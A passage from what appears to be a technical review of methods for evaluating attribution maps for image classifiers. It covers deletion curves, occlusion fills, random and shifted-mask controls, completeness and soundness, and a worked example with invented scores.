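| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Blurring attribution maps improved their ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons and their ROAD scores in 78 of 81. Song and colleagues point out that blurring cannot add information about the network, so a better score doesn't prove a map is more informative. Blurring could still make the existing information more useful by averaging out errors. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of bias because they contain no information to improve.

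### Leaving patches out

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, but a vision transformer treats a picture as a set of patches labelled with their positions. Jain and colleagues could therefore remove patches from the transformer's input without replacing them. The small transformer they tested kept most of its original predictions even with large parts of the picture missing, and its LIME map now did clearly better than a random one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows more pictures that transformers classify correctly with patches left out, while a ResNet-50 misclassifies the masked versions.

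An input with missing patches is also unlike the training data, but this mismatch seems to do little harm. When Jain and colleagues retrained the transformer with half of the patches missing, it behaved much as before, whereas the same retraining greatly improved the ResNet. The main limitation is that the method works only for networks that process separate patches, and it can't test rankings of pixels within a patch.

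### Generated content

Image generators can fill occluded patches with realistic content. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion to repaint the patches that a map ranks highest, covering between 10% and 50% of the picture. It prompts the generator with the classifier's second most likely class and checks whether the prediction changes to that class. A switch to "jigsaw puzzle" doesn't count unless that was already the second choice. The metric also gives a map less credit if the evidence for the new class appears outside the repainted patches, unless the original map for that class already marked those places.

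Their results fit the idea that ordinary fills favour scattered maps. On convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first in all three ordinary tests (deleting, blurring or using the mean colour), but Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method, ranked first in the new test. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad benefited from its scattered pixels. But the new test also merges each map into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which could lower SmoothGrad's rank by itself.

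The new test also separated real maps from random ones more clearly. For ResNet-50, on a scale from the worst map to the best, the average distance between the real methods and a random map was 0.49 with the new test, compared with 0.22 for the mean colour and 0.26 for deletion. In a study with 22 people, participants usually preferred the maps that the new test ranked first, but this shows only that the maps look convincing, not that they are faithful.

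The generator limits what the test can cover, because it could draw only 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes well enough for the ResNet to recognise them, and repainting is slow. A changed prediction is also hard to interpret, because the generator adds evidence for another class as well as removing the old evidence. If it paints a convincing cat over a dog's paws, the ResNet may predict "cat" even though the paws contributed little to the original prediction of "dog".

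*Back to the Baseline* raises a different objection to generators that restore a plausible scene. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A good map marks the snow, but the generator replaces it with more snow, so the score hardly changes and the test penalises the correct map. In another example from the paper, a structured mask and a random one led to nearly the same reconstruction, which would give both maps similar deletion scores.

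Researchers can check for some of these problems by deleting the same number of items at random. If random deletion lowers the score just as much, the drop is weak evidence about the map's quality. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) includes this check in a test that regenerates the input.

### Fills built from the model

Black or grey areas may still affect a network's prediction, even though they look empty to people. In *Back to the Baseline*, a ResNet50 confidently assigned classes to images made up entirely of a common fill. The standard fills that removed information best also moved images furthest from the training data.

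The researchers therefore search for a picture that is effectively empty to the network. They start with the average strength of each spatial frequency in the training images, which keeps the texture fairly natural. They then adjust how the frequencies line up until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are as close to zero as possible. If the search succeeds, only the constant terms of the final layer affect the output. They use pieces of this picture as the fill.

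This fill removed more information than the standard ones while keeping pictures closer to the data. But the comparison somewhat favours it, because the researchers measured distance from the data in the same layer whose activations they had minimised. They also note that the search may not find the best fill, and each network needs its own. A picture that is neutral as a whole may also stop being neutral when the test pastes pieces of it into a photograph and creates new edges.

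### Correcting the network's output

The most recent repair leaves both the network and the fill as they are. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that finds a tumour in a full brain scan but predicts "healthy" when black patches cover other parts of the scan. The tumour is still visible. Their method, MCal, passes the network's raw class scores *z* through one additional linear layer:

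$$z' = Wz + b$$

During training, the layer receives the scores for partly covered inputs and learns to reproduce the class the network predicted for the full input. With two classes, it has only six adjustable numbers. Sridhar and colleagues recommend training a separate layer for each level of occlusion because the bias grows as more of the input is covered. In tests on medical images, exam questions and tables of patient data, MCal often reduced missingness bias more than retraining the whole model, although retraining worked better on the brain scans.

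The bias is measured by comparing how often the model predicts each class for full and for covered inputs. A low value doesn't guarantee sensible predictions, because a model that guessed at random on covered inputs would show no bias if it predicted each class as often as it does for full inputs.

MCal can also overcorrect, because its training target stays "tumour" even when the black patches hide the tumour. Suppose covering half of a scan lowers the lead of "tumour" over "healthy" by 3 points on average, and the layer learns to add those 3 points back. A scan whose lead fell by 8 points still shows a drop of 5, so the correction preserves differences between scans. But if 1 of the 3 points was lost because the patches hid real evidence, MCal adds that point back too, and the corrected deletion curve understates how much the network depends on the covered regions.

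## How to tell a concentrated model from a faulty map

Even with a careful choice of fill, a deletion curve that drops early is ambiguous. The model may depend on a few regions that the map ranks first, but its confidence may also fall after any damage to the image, or because of the pattern the first holes make. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares three attribution methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The curve for Integrated Gradients drops by far the most steeply at first, then levels off. The review associates this with adversarial examples, and says that occlusion and relevance propagation avoid them. We need further comparisons to tell what caused an early drop.

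### A random order on the same picture

The simplest control is to delete pixels from the same picture in random order. If the network's score falls as fast as it does when pixels are deleted in the map's order, the steep drop comes from the network or from the values used to fill in the deleted pixels.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* used this control on a vision transformer before and after pruning, using black as the fill. The last column shows the map's area divided by the network's confidence on the intact picture.

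| Network | Intact confidence | Deletion AUC, map | Deletion AUC, random order | Advantage of map | Map's AUC / confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.775 | 0.216 | 0.394 | 0.18 | 0.265 |
| Trained further, not pruned | 0.889 | 0.210 | 0.385 | 0.18 | 0.223 |
| 70% of weights removed | 0.857 | 0.180 | 0.317 | 0.14 | 0.197 |
| 90% of weights removed | 0.591 | 0.084 | 0.093 | 0.01 | 0.131 |

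Removing 90% of the weights made the network fragile without improving its maps. The deletion AUC fell from 0.216 to 0.084, which would usually be read as a large improvement in the maps. Lower confidence explains only part of the drop, since the AUC still halves after the division that corrects for it. Fragility explains the rest, because deleting features in random order lowers the pruned network's score almost as fast as deleting them in the map's order. Another test in the paper supports this: after a random 10% of the internal units were replaced with their average activations, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy and the heavily pruned one kept 2%.

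The advantage over a random order is also biased, because it shrinks when the random area is small. The map's area is 45% below the random area for the original network and 43% below it at 70% pruning, so the drop in advantage from 0.18 to 0.14 is weak evidence that the maps got worse. At 90% pruning, the random curve falls so fast that even a perfect map could beat it only by a small margin.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends adding a brute-force search for the occlusion order that lowers the score fastest. If even the best order lowers the score slowly, the model doesn't depend on a few regions. If the best order lowers it quickly but the map's order doesn't, the map has missed regions the model depends on. With ten regions the search needs at most 1,024 pictures, but with thousands of pixels an exhaustive search is impossible. The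 search may also find holes that confuse the network instead of regions that contain evidence.

### Random regions of the same shape

Scattered random pixels are an unfair control for a coarse map, because masking isolated pixels does extra damage. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) tried to separate this damage from the effect of the pixels' location. The researchers took the *N* pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and masked a random selection of them. This lowered VGG-16's score faster than masking pixels in Grad-CAM's order or in a fully random order, so both the location and the isolation of the pixels mattered. The advantage over Grad-CAM's order was greatest when about half of the *N* pixels were masked. We would expect the most artificial edges at that point, because if a share *p* of the pixels is masked at random, the probability that exactly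 one of two neighbours is masked is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half.

A fairer control covers the same number of regions, with the same sizes and shapes, in random places, for example by shifting the mask of the top regions across the picture. The shapes should match because a mask that follows the picture's content can add shape information, as *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) notes; a bird-shaped hole may still suggest a bird. If covering the top regions lowers the score far more than applying the shifted masks does, the content of those regions matters. If the score drops equally in both cases, we can learn little about the map from the drop.

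Shifted copies often land on the background, though, so a map that always marked the middle of the picture might pass. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes two maps made without using the model, a blob in the centre and a map of the picture's edges. The study tested detectors of AI-generated product photographs and compared 17 maps, including these two, with a random map. A map passed if the 95% interval for its advantage over the random map was entirely above zero.

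Their first repaired detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map beat the random one. On the detector they finally selected, 12 of the 17 maps passed on edited photographs and 8 passed on fully generated ones. The centre and edge maps never passed. A map can therefore fail this control because the detector barely responds to the picture, and the same method may pass on another detector.

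All these results used a blurred fill. On the first detector, switching from blur to the average colour reversed the sign of the advantage for the researchers' own region-based methods. They did not repeat this check on the selected detector, so we don't know how many of the 12 maps would pass with another fill.

### The gap between the two deletion orders

*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) compared three orders: highest scores first, random, and lowest scores first. The two ordered curves can correct each other. Suppose covering *k* regions costs the network *d*ₖ whichever regions they are, in addition to the evidence they contain. If *m*ₖ and *l*ₖ are the scores without this damage, the curves for most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first deletion are

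$$M_k = m_k - d_k, \qquad L_k = l_k - d_k$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the damage:

$$L_k - M_k = l_k - m_k$$

The average of this difference is the area between the curves. In the ideal additive case, the areas under the two curves are (1 + *G*)/2 and (1 − *G*)/2, so the area between them equals the Gini index *G*.

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) combines the two occlusion orders, top features first and bottom features first, into a measure called symmetric relevance gain. This measure ranked attribution methods consistently across 40 ways of occluding features, which suggests that much of the fill's effect is common to both orders and cancels out. The cancellation is imperfect when the top pixels are scattered and the bottom ones form a solid background, because the fill then damages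 the image differently in each order.

It also helps to keep the separate curves for occluding the most relevant regions first and the least relevant regions first. An early drop in the first curve and a late drop in the second indicate that the top regions are both necessary and nearly sufficient. Early drops in both suggest that the network is fragile or needs many regions together, while late drops in both suggest redundant evidence. If the score drops early only when the least relevant regions are occluded first, the ranking is wrong. Regions tied at zero relevance can distort the least-relevant-first curve from the first step.

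### A new map after each removal

A fixed removal order cannot account for evidence that becomes important only after other evidence is removed. *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification* (2024) deals with this by removing the most influential part of each of two faces, remeasuring the influence of the remaining parts, and repeating.

As with erasing, recomputing the map after occluding the top features can reveal spare evidence if the score stays high. If the score collapses, a complete attribution method must give a faint map whether the network was concentrated or fragile, so recomputing can't distinguish between the two.

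Applying a poor attribution method repeatedly does not fix it. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) tested Iterative Delete on chest X-rays. This method removes the pixels with the strongest gradients and processes the image again. For enlarged hearts, its overlap with an expert's box was 0.30, 0.26 and 0.30 on three networks, compared with 0.35, 0.25 and 0.45 for a single gradient map. However, an expert's box shows where the disease is, which may not be the part of the image the network uses.

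### Tasks with a known answer

All the tests so far infer which regions are important from how the model responds to damaged inputs. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) points out that this approach misjudges redundant features. It instead alters the data so that a model must use certain features to reach high accuracy.

Bin Zaqy and Bent designed a network so that they knew which half of each picture could affect its prediction. One half determined the direction of an output vector and the other determined its length, through separate branches. The final prediction used only the direction, so nothing in the length half could change it. Even so, standard Grad-CAM placed 72% of its attribution on the length half when the network predicted directions in space. Across the standard methods and three versions of the task, the share ranged from 24% to 72%.

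The cause was the quantity that the maps explained. The standard versions weighted each location by

$$w = \sqrt{g_{\text{turn}}^2 + g_{\text{stretch}}^2}$$

where the two terms measure how strongly the location turns the vector and how strongly it stretches it. Stretching the vector changes the raw output but not the prediction. Keeping only the turning term put at least 99.96% of the attribution on the correct half. With the standard map, covering the irrelevant half would remove most of the attribution and leave the prediction exactly as it was.

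The 72% comes from 30 test pictures and a network with unusually strict separation. As the researchers let the length branch use more information from the relevant half, the difference between the corrected and standard gradient maps fell from 0.63 to 0.40. In networks that processed both halves together, the difference almost disappeared for Grad-CAM. The experiment shows how badly a standard method can fail, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

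A map can also leave out every irrelevant region and still miss much of what the model uses, so a known-answer test can't replace deletion. On photographs of objects, Bin Zaqy and Bent deleted the top-ranked pixels and measured how far the predicted pose turned. It turned 48.9° with the standard target, 49.2° with another target that ignored the discarded information, and 63.0° with their full method.

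With real photographs, the correct answer may be uncertain. Kuturin and colleagues used the area that an editing tool was supposed to change as their reference, but for one image generator, a median of 34.5% of the changed area was outside the intended area.

### Deletions inside and outside an object

Segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, provide a target region for each object. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, start from the average class probability *s* inside the object. They replace the highest-scoring 20% of the pixels inside it with the mean colour and measure the relative drop:

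$$D = \frac{s-s'}{s}$$

Here *s*′ is the new average probability inside the object. They then do the same with the top 20% of the pixels outside it. A large drop from the inside pixels counts in the map's favour, and a large change from the outside pixels counts against it as "leakage".

A method that masks grid cells and records the drop did best on both measures, as expected, since it works almost like the test. Mixing its map with a gradient map gave larger inside drops than the gradient map alone in all 17 runs. Broader maps scored better on insertion, which also changed the ranking of the methods.

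The inside measure is a reasonable test of whether the map finds important pixels within the object. The outside measure is harder to interpret. If a network recognises boats partly by the water around them, a map that correctly ranks the water highly will produce a large outside drop, so the leakage is in the model. The test also covers the top 20% of pixels outside the object, even if the map gives them almost no attribution. If the object fills a tenth of the picture, the test covers 2% of the picture inside the object and 18% outside.

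The fill may have affected one result. For the gradient method on the DeepLabV3 network, the relative change in probability from covering pixels outside the object averaged about 2.57 in absolute value, or 257%. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so in some pictures it must have risen to over three times its original value. Covering random pixels outside the object would show whether almost any covered background has this effect.

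### Evidence for the wrong label

A mask can also create evidence for a wrong label. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022), Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues took a photograph of a bird, for which a network's "frog" probability was almost zero, and searched for a mask that would raise that probability. With the mask they found, it averaged 0.71 over all numbers of visible pixels. If a method can justify any label in this way, its map for the correct label is weak evidence too.

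They therefore test maps for two properties, which they call completeness and soundness. This completeness is different from the rule that attributions add up to the change in output. Let *f* be the network's probability for a label on the intact picture and *A* the insertion AUC of the map for that label, starting from grey. Leaving aside thresholds for very small probabilities, the scores are

$$\text{completeness} = \min\left(\frac{A}{f},1\right), \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\left(\frac{f}{A},1\right)$$

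Completeness is low when the map can't recover the probability the network gave the label, and soundness is low when the map produces a higher probability than the network did. In one photograph, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. The table shows the lower of the two labels' scores for each method.

| Method | *A* for "desk" | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
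| Optimised mask, more smoothing | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Optimised mask, less smoothing | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Earlier mask method | 0.43 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The less smooth mask has the best insertion result for "desk", but it fails on soundness because it also raises "desktop computer" from 0.13 to 0.29. The earlier method never exaggerates a label's score, but it recovers too little of the score for either label. Soundness alone is not enough, because a map that marked nothing useful for any label would also be perfectly sound.

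Low completeness does not always mean the map is faulty. If the model is additive, the map is correct and the grey picture scores zero, *A*/*f* equals (1 + *G*)/2, so a correct map scores only 0.5 when the evidence is spread evenly. Comparing the map with a random order and a brute-force search can show whether a better map was possible.

### Criteria that reverse each other's rankings

Gupta and colleagues' example has no single winner, and more data would not necessarily produce one. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that a different map of the same prediction can score best under each of three common criteria. Their example model has four features and scores 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

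| Attributions | Top two features | Error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | Drop when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Drop when the top two go (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The map in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, yet keeping only its two leading features gives a score of just 1. Features 3 and 4 look minor individually, but removing both lowers the score by 19 points. The criteria disagree because they measure different things, not because anything in this example is noisy or out-of-distribution.

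Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness means accuracy, and that we can't judge a map's accuracy until we decide what it should show. That depends on how the map will be used. In the United States, for example, lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points of risk only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that divides the joint effect equally gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But the applicant would benefit more from correcting either omitted factor, which would lower the risk by 4 points.

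We can choose the test for a sparse map to suit the conclusion we want to draw. If we use the remaining attribution to predict the remaining score, the sizes of the attributions must predict the drops in score when regions are occluded. To conclude that the model is concentrated in the top regions, we have to test both removing them and keeping only them. Complete methods all produce attributions that add up to the change in output, so checking this sum, which Sarpong and Commey list as another measure of faithfulness, does not help us choose between them.

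Some questions are better answered by testing the model than by reading an attribution map. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* shows that, under its conditions, we can't conclude that people who use complete and linear methods identify spurious features better than by guessing. Covering a particular region in several ways and checking how the model's output changes is a more direct test of whether that region matters.

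### The ten-region map, step by step

We can now apply these comparisons to the map with attributions of 0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.06, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0. Suppose four networks have this same map. The networks and scores below are invented.

- The concentrated network is additive, and its contributions equal the map's scores.
- The fragile network loses half of its remaining score whenever we cover a region, whichever region it is.
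- The redundant network keeps its full score as long as region 1 or region 9 is visible.
- The misexplained network is additive, but its contributions are in the opposite order, so region 10 contributes 0.50 and region 1 nothing.

The regions are equal squares that don't touch, so any three of them match the top three in number, size and shape. We break ties by region number. Every result in the table is a percentage of the intact score.

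| Comparison (invented scores) | Concentrated | Fragile | Redundant | Misexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area, map's order | 15% | 15% | 85% | 85% |
| Area, random order | 50% | 15% | 68% | 50% |
| Area, reverse order | 85% | 15% | 95% | 15% |
| Top three covered | 13% | 12.5% | 100% | 99% |
| Three random regions covered | 70% | 12.5% | 93% | 70% |
| Only the top three visible | 87% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
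| Most damaging three covered | 13% | 12.5% | 0% | 13% |

Covering the top three regions leaves 13% of the attribution in every case, and the deletion curves of the concentrated and fragile networks are almost identical. If their intact scores are 0.90 and 0.60, the areas under the curves before dividing by the intact score are 0.137 and 0.090, which makes the map look better for the fragile network. This impression is wrong, because deleting the regions in random order raises the area to 50% of the intact score for the concentrated network but leaves it at 15% for the fragile one.

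For the concentrated network, the top three regions are necessary and nearly sufficient, but soundness is still worth checking. If the same method explains "wolf", which the network gives a probability of 0.05, and its map has an insertion AUC of 0.20, the soundness is only 0.25. We should then trust the removal results more than the 87% that remains when only the top three regions are visible.

For the fragile network, the next step is to change the fill. If the area for a random order rises from 15% to 45% with a blurred fill, the black squares caused most of the drop. If it stays near 15% with every fill, the network may need all ten regions together, and an even map would describe it better.

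When we cover regions in the map's order, the redundant and misexplained networks both have an area under the curve of 85%, but their curves have different shapes. After we cover eight regions, the redundant network still has its full score and the misexplained one has 75%. Showing only the top three regions separates them more clearly, because the redundant network keeps its full score and the misexplained one keeps only 1%. If we cover region 1 in the redundant network and compute a new map, a complete method that gives irrelevant regions zero must assign all the attribution to region 9. Covering both regions brings the score to zero, so the original map showed one of two sufficient regions.

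In the misexplained network, the brute-force search finds regions 8, 9 and 10, which the map ranked last. This model is as concentrated as the first, but its map is wrong. We can run the same explanation method on a network when we already know which region it relies on. If the method marks the wrong region there too, we should distrust its other maps. If it marks the right one, the error may be specific to this network or photograph.
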